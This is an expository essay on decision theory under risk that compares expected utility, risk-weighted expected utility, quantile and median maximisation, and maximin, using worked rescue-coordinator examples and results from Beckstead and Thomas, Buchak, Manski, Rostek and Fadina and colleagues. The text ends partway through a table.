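Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of the value of gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A *reckless* theory ranks a tiny chance of a big enough prize above any given sure good. On a *timid* theory, it is sometimes not worth accepting a very slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. Wilkinson calls nearly the same thing as recklessness fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines fanaticism to include disasters too, so that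 a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme disaster is worse than any given bad outcome.

Median maximisers are timid. They would turn down the 693rd trade however large the prize, because it takes the ticket's chance of winning below one half. The ticket-holder with logarithmic utility also stops early, but is still reckless, because they would accept all 50,000 trades if each one multiplied the number of digits in the prize by ten, instead of the prize itself. A concave utility function prevents recklessness only if it is bounded.

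Trade n swaps a chance of 10ⁿ⁻¹ years for a slightly smaller chance of 10ⁿ years. Under independence, dividing both chances by the chance that the current ticket works doesn't change which option an agent prefers. The choice is then between 10ⁿ⁻¹ years for certain and a 0.999 chance of 10ⁿ years. An expected-utility maximiser who refuses the trade must therefore give 10ⁿ years at most about 0.1% more utility than 10ⁿ⁻¹ years, if no extra years has utility 0. A median maximiser refuses because the trade would take the overall chance of getting the years below one half, and would accept the same trade if they started from certainty.

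### Accepting long shots, bounding utility or ignoring small chances

One reply is to accept the long shots. Carlsmith defends taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving one for certain, arguing that the possible gain can be worth a probable failure. But he says he doesn't know how to distinguish a reasonable 1% chance from a "pascalian" one. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that our intuitions about arbitrarily large prizes may be unreliable. But they show that reckless theories, even those that reject expected utility, must deny one of two very plausible dominance principles. Given a few weak assumptions, a reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

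Another reply is to give utility an upper limit. If saving more and more people brings utility ever closer to 1, no promise can outweigh its own improbability indefinitely, and both St Petersburg and the mugger lose their force. Carlsmith's best guess is that the solution is something of this sort, though he expects not to like it. Bounded utility keeps all four axioms, but at a price in what it implies about large amounts. Beckstead and Thomas compare two coin tosses:

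- Heads brings 10¹⁰ years of happy life, and tails brings an hour of misery.
- Heads brings 10⁸⁰ years of happy life, and tails brings an hour and one second of misery.

If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the limit, the first is better, so one second of misery outweighs a gain of 70 orders of magnitude. They also imagine a utopia whose inhabitants are almost sure that its past was good. If it was, the world is already near the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an option that benefits only a few people, and does so only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true. Bounding utility can therefore itself favour options that will probably benefit no one.

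One of their arguments against timidity starts from a gamble identical to option C, a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people. Suppose a timid coordinator holds that a 0.099 chance of saving people is never better than this, however many it would save. The first step changes C so that success saves 10,000 people, except in one success out of a hundred, when it saves 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further step multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer person in the exceptional case. After 1,000 steps, the coordinator has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. If every step was an improvement, transitivity makes the last gamble better than C, and the coordinator was wrong. A defender of bounded utility has to deny that every step was an improvement, and it is uncomfortable to say which one was not.

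Monton proposes instead to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Beckstead and Thomas object that this rule gives no sensible answer if every outcome has a very small probability, as in a gamble on a number of years drawn at random between 0 and 1. The rule's answer also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years counts in full if we treat it as one outcome, but counts for nothing if we divide it into enough slightly different decades.

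They call their repair *tail discounting*. It ignores a fixed small share of the worst results and an equal share of the best, takes the expectation of the rest, and uses the ignored tails only to break ties. This avoids both problems, but it ranks options strangely when probabilities are close to the ignored share. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability slightly below that share is no better than creating one life with a probability slightly above it. As the ignored share on each side approaches one half, only the median remains, so the median maximiser's abrupt stop after 692 trades is an extreme case of the same behaviour.

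### One formula for all the readings

The economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982 that a chooser might weight the possible results by their rank as well as their probability. Menahem Yaari published a version in 1987 that keeps utility linear in money, and Buchak later developed Quiggin's theory into *risk-weighted expected utility*. List the possible amounts from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. The value of an option is then

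V(X) = u(x₁) + r(P(X ≥ x₂)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(P(X ≥ xₙ)) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

The *risk function* r turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. It never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Buchak explains the formula as a series of steps up from the worst result. Option D saves ten people for certain and a further 35 with probability 0.8. An expectation maximiser gives those 35 a weight of 0.8, so D's value is 10 + 0.8 × 35 = 38. Someone who cares more about the worse outcomes might use r(p) = p². The 35 then get a weight of 0.64, which lowers D's value to 32.4.

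With u(x) = x, each of the readings is a special case:

| Risk function r(p) | What the formula gives | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| p | Expectation | C |
| 0 up to p = 0.5, then 1 | Median | B |
| 0 up to p = 0.75, then 1 | 0.25-quantile | D |
| 0 below p = 1, then 1 | Guaranteed minimum | A |
| p² | A mean weighted towards the worse results | A |
| √p | A mean weighted towards the better results | C |

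A τ-quantile maximiser gives full weight to every step with a better than 1 − τ chance and none to the others. Once we have settled what utility is, choosing a reading of "maximise" therefore means choosing r. Buchak leaves open whether r must be strictly increasing or continuous. Requiring either would exclude the quantiles and the guaranteed minimum. Every permitted r ranks a dominant option at least as high as the option it dominates. A strictly increasing r would always rank it higher, which a single quantile does not. Buchak also notes that enough background uncertainty, of the kind Tarsney describes, would lead even a cautious chooser to the option with the higher expectation.

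### Buchak's case for a risk function

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak contrasts two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at something very valuable. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected utility theory has to describe both with a concave utility function, although only the first drinker values the second cup less.

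Our coordinators have the same problem. The first has a square-root utility and is cautious because additional lives matter less. The second has a linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p², and is cautious because of the risk itself. They value options that save either x people or nobody identically. Both value B the same as saving 18 people for certain, and C the same as saving 10. Now suppose 10,000 other people are safe whatever happens, and both coordinators count them in the total. The first switches from A to C, because the square root is almost linear between 10,000 and 11,000, while the second still chooses A.

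Rabin's calibration theorem makes it harder to explain all caution by the curvature of utility. Suppose that, at every level of wealth, someone would turn down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100. If this person maximises expected utility and the utility is concave, the utility of an extra dollar must fall to 10/11 or less of its previous level each time wealth rises by 210 dollars. The utility of winning then has an upper limit, however large the prize, and the limit is so low that the person must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum. Few people who refuse the small bet would refuse the large one whatever the prize.

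Buchak's other main evidence is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets it out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
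| 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. These preferences violate independence, because the gambles in each pair differ only on the last 11 tickets, where gamble 1 matches gamble 3 and gamble 2 matches gamble 4. Maximising expected utility therefore cannot produce them, whatever the utility of money. Maximising risk-weighted utility can. For example, if r(p) = p² and utility is the square root of the prize in millions, gamble 1 has a value of 1 against 0.992 for gamble 2, and gamble 4 has a value of 0.022 against 0.012 for gamble 3.

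In Buchak's view, such preferences can be rational, because rationality doesn't settle how much weight to give to what happens if things go badly. That weight also affects what it means to do the most good. Suppose one of two charities is effective and the other is ineffective, and each is equally likely to be the effective one. Each 100 dollars does 2 units of good at the effective charity and 1 at the ineffective one. Giving 200 dollars to one charity does either 2 or 4 units of good, while splitting the money equally does 3 for certain. An expectation maximiser is indifferent between the two options. A donor with r(p) = p² values giving to one charity at 2.5 and splitting at 3, so the donor splits the money.

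### Objections to the risk function

Defenders of expected utility can reply to Allais by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after passing up a certain million may involve regret, which makes it worse than getting nothing in a lottery where nothing was the likely result. If those are different outcomes, the usual preferences no longer violate independence. But if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, they can make almost any choices fit the axioms, which then rule out very little.

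Buchak's critics also think independence is right as it stands, for the reason Carlsmith gives. Buchak keeps a weaker condition that applies only when the options rank the possible states in the same order from worst to best. The critics argue that someone who gives up the full independence axiom will sometimes pay to avoid free information, and may depart from their own plans.

A risk function doesn't remove the problem of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a prize y with probability p is worth r(p) × u(y), if getting nothing has utility 0. If r(p) is above zero and utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize makes that value as large as we like. A donor with r(p) = p² would demand a bigger promise from Pascal's mugger than an expectation maximiser would, but would still hand over the money. To refuse every such promise, the donor must have a bounded utility function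 or give some small probabilities no weight, as the quantile maximisers do.

Mogensen raises a difficulty about decisions that affect several people. Two people each have a welfare of 5, and both have the risk function r(p) = p². A coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The toss has a risk-weighted value of 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 for each person, which adds up to 5.5, compared with 10 without the toss. Yet total welfare would be 11 however the coin landed, so someone who applies r to each person's prospects and then adds the results will turn down a certain increase in the total. Applying r to the total avoids this, but Mogensen argues that this approach can't be justified as respect for each person's own attitude to risk.

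## What does a median or quantile maximiser do?

Median and quantile maximisers choose the largest chance of falling short that they will tolerate, τ, and score each option by the largest amount for which the chance of getting less is below τ. This rule violates the independence axiom, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't justify it and the case for it must rest on other grounds.

### τ as a dial for caution

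A chooser with a lower τ is more cautious. Rostek points out that this measure of caution applies to both small and large gambles, doesn't depend on how much the chooser already has, and puts all quantile maximisers in a single order. Expected utility has no such measure, because one person's utility may curve more sharply than another's over small sums and less sharply over large ones, so that neither is more cautious overall.

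Manski's *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* contains a search problem in which we can turn the dial and watch the behaviour change. A seller requests n independent offers at once, pays c for each request, and keeps the best offer. If H is the cumulative distribution of a single offer, the chance that all n offers are at most x is H(x)ⁿ. The τ-quantile of the seller's net gain is therefore

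H⁻¹(τ^(1/n)) − cn

Suppose that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 100 dollars and each request costs 5. The quantile is then 100τ^(1/n) − 5n. At τ = 0.1 it is highest with six requests, at the median with three, and at τ = 0.9 with one. More requests mainly protect against getting only low offers, which matters most to a cautious seller. (A seller who maximises the expectation is indifferent between three requests and four.)

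Manski also interprets τ in a way that may help someone choose it. If we have to predict an option's result with a single number, and each unit of overestimation is (1 − τ)/τ times as bad as a unit of underestimation, then the τ-quantile is the prediction with the lowest expected loss. At τ = 0.25, overestimating by ten lives is three times as bad as underestimating by ten. At the median the two errors are equally bad, but Manski sees no compelling reason to treat the median as the neutral setting.

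### Changing the scale

The central mathematical fact about quantiles is *ordinality*. If φ is any increasing, continuous change of scale, then

Q_τ(φ(X)) = φ(Q_τ(X))

Converting every amount to the new scale and then taking the quantile gives the same answer as taking the quantile and then converting it. A change of scale changes the amounts but keeps their order and probabilities, so the running total of probabilities reaches τ at the same outcome. For the expectation, however, E(φ(X)) and φ(E(X)) generally differ unless φ is a straight line.

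Option A saves 40 people for certain. A new option, G, saves 100 people with probability 0.6 and otherwise saves one. We can count either lives or the logarithm of lives (to base 10). With the logarithm, going from one life to ten is as big a step as going from ten to 100.

| What the coordinator maximises | A | G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of lives | 40 | 60.4 | G |
| Mean logarithm of lives | 1.60 | 1.20 | A |
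| Median number of lives | 40 | 100 | G |
| Median logarithm of lives | 1.60 | 2 | G |

Changing the scale reverses the ranking by mean but not the ranking by median. A ranks first by 0.25-quantile on both scales, so the agreement between scales does not depend on how bold or cautious the maximiser is. Anyone who maximises an expectation must first say which scale to average on, a step that maximising a quantile does not require.

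### A property that only quantiles have

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, consider rules that assign a number to an option using only its amounts and their probabilities. They prove that such a rule R satisfies R(φ(X)) = φ(R(X)) for all increasing, continuous φ if and only if it is a quantile, so quantiles are the only ordinal rules of this kind. They allow φ to have flat stretches, and they count both a lower and an upper quantile at each level τ. These differ only when the running total of probability equals τ at some point. For a fair coin toss between saving nobody and saving 100 people, the lower median is 0 and the upper median is 100. Q(τ), as defined earlier, is the lower quantile.

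The core of the proof is short. Let U be a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and let p be the value that the rule gives it. If X can take any value within its range, without gaps, its quantile function Q_X is increasing and continuous, and Q_X(U) has the same distribution as X. Ordinality then gives

R(X) = R(Q_X(U)) = Q_X(R(U)) = Q_X(p)

So the rule gives every such X its p-quantile, with the same p throughout.

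Options with gaps between their possible outcomes need a further argument. D, for example, saves either 10 people or 45. If we bend the scale between 10 and 45 and leave the rest unchanged, neither of D's possible amounts moves, so D's value can't move either. This rules out any value between 10 and 45, including 38, D's expectation. Fadina and colleagues then show that the rule must use the same level p for options with gaps as for the others.

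The theorem extends a result from Christopher Chambers's *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions* (2009) about rules that use only the ranking of the amounts. Chambers needed ordinality, respect for dominance, and a technical form of continuity, but required ordinality only for strictly increasing changes of scale. Fadina and colleagues also require it for changes of scale with flat stretches, which lets them drop the other two conditions. Respect for dominance then follows, partly because if φ never lowers an amount, R(φ(X)) = φ(R(X)) ≥ R(X), so improving an option's results in this way never lowers its value.

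They also state the result in terms of preferences. Suppose someone's ranking of options depends only on amounts and probabilities, and every option is exactly as good as some sure amount. Suppose also that if Y is at least as good as X, it remains so when the amounts in both go through the same increasing, continuous change of scale. Then this person maximises a quantile, minimises one, or is indifferent between all options.

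Among options without gaps, the median is the only rule that also commutes with *decreasing* changes of scale, such as counting deaths instead of survivors. If 100 people are in danger, maximising the median number of survivors is the same as minimising the median number of deaths, but maximising the 0.25-quantile of survivors is the same as minimising the 0.75-quantile of deaths.

The theorem gives a reason to maximise a quantile only to someone who already thinks that the spacing of the amounts shouldn't matter. That view is reasonable for letter grades but harder to hold about lives, because saving 1,000 people instead of 50 means that 950 more people live.

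### Recovering beliefs and τ from choices

Fadina and colleagues assume that the probabilities are known. Rostek instead asks what we could learn from a person's choices alone. Leonard Savage answered this question for expected utility in 1954 by deriving both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In this setting, an option is a list of what happens in each state of the world, and nobody supplies the states' probabilities.

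Under Rostek's main axiom, each option has a *pivotal event*. Suppose an option saves nobody in fog, 45 people in wind and 100 in calm weather, and the coordinator gives these conditions probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. For a median maximiser, the pivotal event is wind. Changing the result in fog to 44 people, or the result in calm weather to a million, would make the option neither better nor worse. Only a change to the result in wind, or one that moves another result past it, can matter. At τ = 0.25 the pivotal event is fog, and at τ = 0.75 it is calm weather. The pivotal event therefore depends on the chooser's attitude to risk, represented by τ, as well as on the possible results and their probabilities.

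The other four axioms are more familiar. The chooser ranks all options consistently, is not indifferent between all of them, and satisfies a continuity condition on events. The chooser's judgement of which of two events is more likely must also not reverse when the results outside those events change. Without this last axiom, the chooser still maximises a quantile, but the "probabilities" behind the choices need not add up as probabilities should.

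Those probabilities are hard to derive from the chooser's preferences. Under Savage's test, someone considers event E more likely than event F if they would rather win a prize if E happens than win the same prize if F happens. But if E has a probability of 0.3 and F has a probability of 0.2, a median maximiser is indifferent, because both bets have a median payoff of zero. Rostek shows that, for such a chooser, the test sorts all events into two classes, those treated as impossible and those treated as certain.

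Rostek solves this by adding a third event, with a probability of, say, 0.25, that overlaps neither E nor F. A bet that pays on E or the third event wins with probability 0.55, and a bet that pays on F or the third event wins with probability 0.45. The median maximiser strictly prefers the first bet, which shows that E is more likely than F. This works for small enough events, and Rostek divides larger events into small ones. The choices fit exactly one set of probabilities.

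Once we know the probabilities, we can work out τ from a quantile maximiser's choices. A quantile maximiser values a bet as highly as its prize if the chance of winning is above 1 − τ, and treats it as worthless otherwise. If the switch comes at a 75% chance of winning, τ is 0.25. Only one value of τ fits these choices, because two people with different values disagree about any bet whose chance of winning lies between their thresholds.

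At τ = 0 and τ = 1, a person's choices no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. Someone who looks only at the worst result cares which events are possible, not how likely they are, so many sets of probabilities are consistent with the same choices.

### What speaks for the rule

The first advantage of quantiles is that they require only a ranking of outcomes. Rostek mentions careers, letter grades and online ratings, which have an order but no natural distances between them. Suppose a treatment leads to full recovery with probability 0.6 and severe disability with probability 0.4, and the alternative leads to moderate disability for certain. A median maximiser takes the treatment without further information. An expected-utility maximiser must first decide how close moderate disability is to each of the other two outcomes. The choice depends on that judgement, so it is arbitrary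 if the utility numbers are arbitrary.

A second advantage is robustness to errors about extreme results. If C's best result turned out to be 10,000 lives instead of 1,000, its expectation would rise from 100 to 1,000 and its median would stay at 0. The same robustness limits how much other people can gain by exaggerating. In one of Rostek's examples, a planner asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1, and builds the average of their answers. If there are 11 citizens with evenly spread wishes, a citizen who wants 0.47 and expects the others to average 0.5 should answer 0.17, which brings the expected average to 0.47. If the planner builds the median answer instead, no citizen can gain by lying. In Rostek's simulations the median gave higher expected welfare at every population size, even though the planner's aim was to maximise the sum of the citizens' utilities.

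Quantiles also exist for distributions that have no mean. For example, a player might receive the winnings from one St Petersburg game and pay out the winnings from another. Both games have infinite expectation, so the expected difference would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The median difference is 0 because the two games are alike. Manski and Mullahy note in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) that expected utility can be undefined in this way whenever extreme utilities are likely enough, while quantile utility is always defined. Rostek adds that distributions without a mean are a practical problem in insurance, finance and studies of income.

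### What the rule ignores

The price of all this is that the rule takes no account of how good or bad the results are on either side of the quantile. Suppose one option saves 49 people for certain. Another saves 50 people with probability 0.51 and otherwise causes an accident that kills 10,000. The medians are 49 and 50, so a median maximiser takes the second option. Its expectation is

0.51 × 50 − 0.49 × 10,000 = −4,874.5 lives

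Raising the death toll to a billion would not change the median maximiser's choice. The size of a gain that is less likely than not doesn't matter either, so a median maximiser would rather save one person for certain than take a 49% chance of saving a million.

Lowering τ reduces this problem but does not remove it. At τ = 0.01, the coordinator would refuse the gamble with the accident but would still ignore any disaster with a probability below 1%. It would also be extremely cautious, preferring to save one person for certain over a 98% chance of saving 1,000.

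*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) calls this insensitivity *locality*, meaning that moving probability around entirely above or entirely below the rule's value leaves that value unchanged. Under mild assumptions, locality characterises a wider family of rules in which the quantile level τ may vary with the amount, so letting τ vary doesn't remove the problem.

Manski proposed using a sequence of quantiles to break the ties that a single quantile leaves. The chooser might compare medians first, then 0.25-quantiles if the medians are equal, and so on. With a full enough sequence, a dominant option always wins, and only the ranking of amounts matters at any stage. But the sequence doesn't help with the accident, because the medians there are 49 and 50. The comparison ends at the first step, and the chooser never reaches a quantile that reflects the deaths.

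Quantile maximisers may also see no value in spreading risk. Suppose 100 people have to cross a dangerous sea, and each ship has an independent 0.6 chance of arriving. If they all take one ship, the median number of survivors is 100. If they split equally between two ships, all survive with probability 0.36, 50 survive with probability 0.48, and nobody survives with probability 0.16, so the median is 50. The median maximiser puts everyone on one ship, although this raises the chance of losing everyone from 16% to 40% and the expected number of survivors is 60 either way. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.25 uses two ships, because the 0.25 quantile is 50 survivors with two ships and 0 with one.

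de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2020), in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, find the same pattern in investment. With two independent risky assets that have the same distribution, an investor below a certain τ splits the money equally and an investor above it puts everything into one of them. With one risky asset and a safe asset that returns r, an investor who puts a share w into the risky asset gets a quantile of

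r + w(Q_τ(R) − r)

where R is the risky return. This is a straight line in w, so the best share is either nothing or everything. An expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility would often hold some of each.

Rostek accepts this limit and says that quantile maximisation should not be used where the spread of outcomes is a concern. Rostek suggests that some applications may need more than one quantile, such as a worst case, a typical case and a best case. Using several quantiles would take some of the spread into account, but the chooser would then have to decide how to weigh them, and any weighted average would again depend on the scale used to measure outcomes.

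### How defenders reply

Defenders of the rule mostly make modest claims for it. Manski, who introduced it, presented it as another possible form of rational behaviour, not as better than expected utility. de Castro and colleagues treat it as a complement to expected utility and do not prescribe it for all problems. They say that some of its recommendations look strange mainly because expected utility has shaped our intuitions. That explanation is plausible for the investor who refuses to diversify, but much less so for the coordinator who accepts a 49% chance of killing 10,000 people to save one more, because people can object to that choice without any theory of expected utility.

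In a later paper, Manski gives a more general defence. A decision maker wants to choose reasonably from the options actually available, so advice should concern that choice, not its consistency with choices the person might have faced instead. Manski therefore asks only that a rule respect dominance, and gives expected utility no special status. This answers critics who appeal to independence, which compares choices across different sets of options. But it offers no positive reason to maximise a quantile, because it applies equally well to the expectation, the guaranteed minimum and many other rules. The option with the accident is not dominated, so Manski's standard permits either taking or refusing it.

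### Quantiles in practice

As de Castro and colleagues mention, the oil, gas and mining industries express quantiles as probabilities of exceeding a given level of production. P90 is the amount a field has a 90% chance of reaching or exceeding, P50 the amount with a 50% chance, and P10 the amount with a 10% chance. These labels run in the opposite direction to τ, so P90 is the 0.1-quantile, P50 is the median, and P10 is the 0.9-quantile. Suppose one field has P90, P50 and P10 estimates of 20, 40 and 80 million barrels, and another has estimates of 10, 50 and 200 million. A company would develop the first if it ranked fields by P90 and the second if it ranked them by P50. Reporting all three numbers describes the uncertainty but doesn't determine which field to choose.

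These estimates also don't add up the way means do. Take ten independent fields, each with a bell-shaped estimate that has a mean of 50 million barrels and a standard deviation of 20 million. Each field's P90 is about 24 million barrels, and the ten P90s sum to 244 million. But good luck in some fields will probably offset bad luck in others, so the P90 of the total is about 419 million.

Banks and insurers use a quantile of losses, called value-at-risk. Rostek notes that they typically use it as a limit and maximise the mean among the portfolios that stay within it, rather than maximising the quantile itself. According to Fadina and colleagues, value-at-risk has dominated banking and insurance for two decades, although recent international banking rules propose replacing it with expected shortfall. Expected shortfall averages the worst results, so unlike value-at-risk it responds to how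 bad they are. Companies that run online services also look at quantiles, because an average can hide a minority of very unhappy customers. Gilbert, Weng and Xu cite Amazon, which reported optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services.

Manski and Mullahy observe that medical researchers who compare treatments by median survival time are in effect using a quantile criterion. The median is convenient when a trial ends before all the patients have died, because it may already be known when the mean is not. But a treatment that gives every patient 12 months has a higher median than one that gives 60% of patients 11 months and the rest 20 years.

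Manski and Mullahy propose using quantiles in public policy, applying them to the spread of welfare across a population instead of the spread of possible results for one decision. A planner who maximises a low quantile is averse to inequality, and the extreme case is John Rawls's rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible. They offer this as an alternative to the mean valuations that health economists use when advising which treatments a health service should fund. The same insensitivity applies here, so a planner who maximises median welfare may disregard what happens to almost half the population.

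### Aiming for a fixed target

A quantile maximiser fixes the probability and maximises the amount. The reverse rule fixes an amount and maximises the chance of reaching it. Manski traces this reverse rule back at least to Harald Cramér in 1930 and calls it maximising "utility mass". For the rescue coordinator, the chance of reaching each target is as follows.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Choice |
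|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | A |
| 45 lives | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | D |
| 50 lives | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | B |
| 51 to 1,000 lives | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | C |

As the target rises, the coordinator moves from A to D, then to B and finally to C, the same order as when τ rises. The two rules are closely related, because we can find the option with the highest median by raising the target until no option has a better than even chance of reaching it. The last option to have such a chance is B, at a target of 50 lives.

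But the target rule belongs to expected utility theory, as Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951. It maximises the expectation of a step-shaped utility like the one that led a coordinator to B earlier, with 1 for reaching the target T and 0 for missing it:

E(u(X)) = 1 × P(X ≥ T) + 0 × P(X < T) = P(X ≥ T)

Maximising the chance of reaching a fixed target therefore satisfies independence. In the earlier example, a 40% risk of a storm made the median maximiser switch from B to A. A coordinator who wants the best chance of saving at least 50 lives stays with B, because the storm risk lowers B's chance from 0.6 to 0.36 while A's remains at zero.

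The target rule also responds to every change in the chance of success. A median maximiser is indifferent between B and saving 50 people for certain, since both have a median of 50, while a coordinator with a target of 50 prefers saving 50 for certain. But a coordinator who converts the amounts to another scale has to convert the target too, or the ranking may change. Fadina and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the target rule, both because of this dependence on scale and because no sure amount is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of reaching the target.

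A coordinator with a fixed target still ignores how far a result falls short of it. If the target is 50 lives saved, saving 49 people counts as no better than killing 10,000, so this coordinator also accepts the 49% chance of the accident over saving 49 people for certain.

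## What does it mean to maximise the guaranteed minimum?

A quantile maximiser who accepts no chance at all of falling short sets τ to 0, and so maximises the guaranteed minimum. Decision theorists studied this rule, under the name *maximin* or maxmin, long before they studied the other quantiles. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, credit it to the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1950. The rule needs no probabilities. The chooser lists the possible states of the world, finds the worst result that each action could have in any of them, and takes the action whose worst result is best. With u(a, s) for the value of action a in state s, the chooser picks the a that maximises

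min over s of u(a, s)

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, recalls that maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to decisions under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then noticed that these rules often recommended decisions nobody would accept, and most theorists turned to expected utility.

*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) illustrates maximin with three decisions and three possible circumstances. The amounts are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars, and the median and expectation below assume that the circumstances are equally likely.

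| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Minimum | Median | Expectation | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | **8** | 4.33 | 12 |
| d₂ | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 7 | 4.33 | 13 |
| d₃ | 5 | 6 | 8 | **5** | 6 | **6.33** | **6** |

Maximin selects d₃, which gains at least 500 dollars, while the other two decisions may lose 700 or 800. If the three circumstances are equally likely, d₃ also has the highest expectation. Maximin still selects d₃ if circumstance 1 has a probability of only 0.1 and the other two are equally likely, even though the expectation is then 865 dollars for d₂ and 680 for d₃.

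The last column is for a different rule, which minimises the largest regret. The *regret* of a decision in a given circumstance is how much less it brings than the best decision for that circumstance. In circumstance 3, d₃ brings 800 dollars and d₂ brings 1,400, so the regret of d₃ is 600 dollars. This rule also selects d₃ here. But if d₂ brought 3,000 dollars in circumstance 3, the largest regret of d₃ would rise to 2,200 dollars, and the rule would select d₂, whose largest regret would be 1,300. Maximin would still select d₃. Manski remarks in *Credible Planning under Uncertainty* that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, although the two are sure to agree only in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable result is the same in every circumstance.

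### Only what is possible matters

Maximin does not use probabilities, even if the chooser has them. Rostek identifies maximin with maximising the 0-quantile, so the chooser's beliefs affect the choice only by determining which results are possible. Option D is worth 10 to a maximin coordinator because it might save as few as ten people, and it would still be worth 10 if the chance of that fell from 0.2 to one in a billion.

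Maximin ignores how likely each state is, and Brafman and Tennenholtz turn this into a test of behaviour. Suppose someone chooses an action when the possible states are those on one list, and chooses the same action when they are those on another. *Closure under union* means that the person also chooses it when the possible states are all those on either list. For policies that choose between two actions, Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that maximin can account for the choices exactly when the policy has this property.

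Their example is Alex, who likes only Swiss chocolate. He will eat an unmarked bar if he knows it is either Swiss or French, and the same holds if any other country replaces France. By closure under union, he will also eat a bar that might come from any of six countries, including Switzerland, even if it is much less likely to be Swiss. Alex hardly seems timid, because the result he most wants to avoid is passing up a Swiss bar, and following a worst-case rule therefore makes him willing to eat a lot of bad chocolate.

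Because maximin ignores likelihood, a tiny change in the facts can change how it ranks the options. Suppose every option in the rescue carries an extra one-in-a-million chance that nobody survives. All four options now have a guaranteed minimum of 0, so they tie with each other and with leaving the crews at base, although A still saves 40 people with probability 0.999999. Ranking by the 0.01-quantile still puts A first, with 40 against 10 for D and 0 for B and C. If only A carried the extra risk, maximin would select D. The coordinator would then accept a one-in-five chance of saving only ten people to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of saving none.

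Harsanyi's best-known objection to maximin has the same structure. Someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but taking the Chicago job means flying there. The plane might crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that nobody who followed the rule could cross a street or drive over a bridge, and Rostek says that maximin agents wouldn't invest or drive.

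Harsanyi gets this result by assuming that the person could not die any other way in the near future. But people also die in accidents in New York, so the worst case is death whichever job the person takes, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either one. Applied literally, maximin will probably leave the choice open more often than it will lead to an overly cautious one.

### Leaving out the remotest cases

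People who use worst-case rules in practice therefore rarely consider everything that could happen. In *robust optimisation*, a method common in engineering and planning, the chooser first fixes a set U of scenarios and then maximises the worst result within that set:

min over s in U of u(a, s)

Suppose ten boats carry ten people each, and each boat has an independent 5% chance of failing to bring its passengers back. All ten might fail, so the guaranteed minimum is 0. If the planner considers only scenarios in which at most two boats fail, the worst result is 80 survivors. Those scenarios have a probability of about 98.8%, so the plan saves at least 80 people with that probability. More generally, if the set of scenarios considered, U, has a probability of at least 1 − τ, the plan has at least that chance of doing as well as its worst result in U. A low quantile gives the same kind of assurance,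 and it too puts no limit on how bad the remaining outcomes can be. The 98.8% also assumes that the boats fail independently, which would be wrong if a single storm could sink them all.

The choice of scenarios can decide the result. Manski points out that decision theory treats any state missing from the list as impossible. If the coordinator leaves out the case in which D saves only ten people, D's minimum rises from 10 to 45 and D beats A. If the coordinator also leaves out B's failure, B wins with 50, and leaving out C's failure makes C win with 1,000. Manski accepts that any list is subjective, but asks the planner to base it on plausible theory and evidence. Leaving out a failure with a probability of 0.9 does not meet that standard.

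### Averaging the worst results

A low quantile, or value-at-risk, sets aside a fixed share of the worst results. *Expected shortfall* averages them instead. For the worst share α,

ES_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(τ) dτ

The worst quarter of D's results consists of a 0.2 chance of saving ten people and a 0.05 chance of saving 45. These average (0.2 × 10 + 0.05 × 45)/0.25 = 17 people saved. B and C each fail with probability above 0.25, so the worst quarter of their results contains only failures.

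| Option | Minimum | Minimum with the one-in-a-million risk | 0.01-quantile with that risk | Expected shortfall over the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
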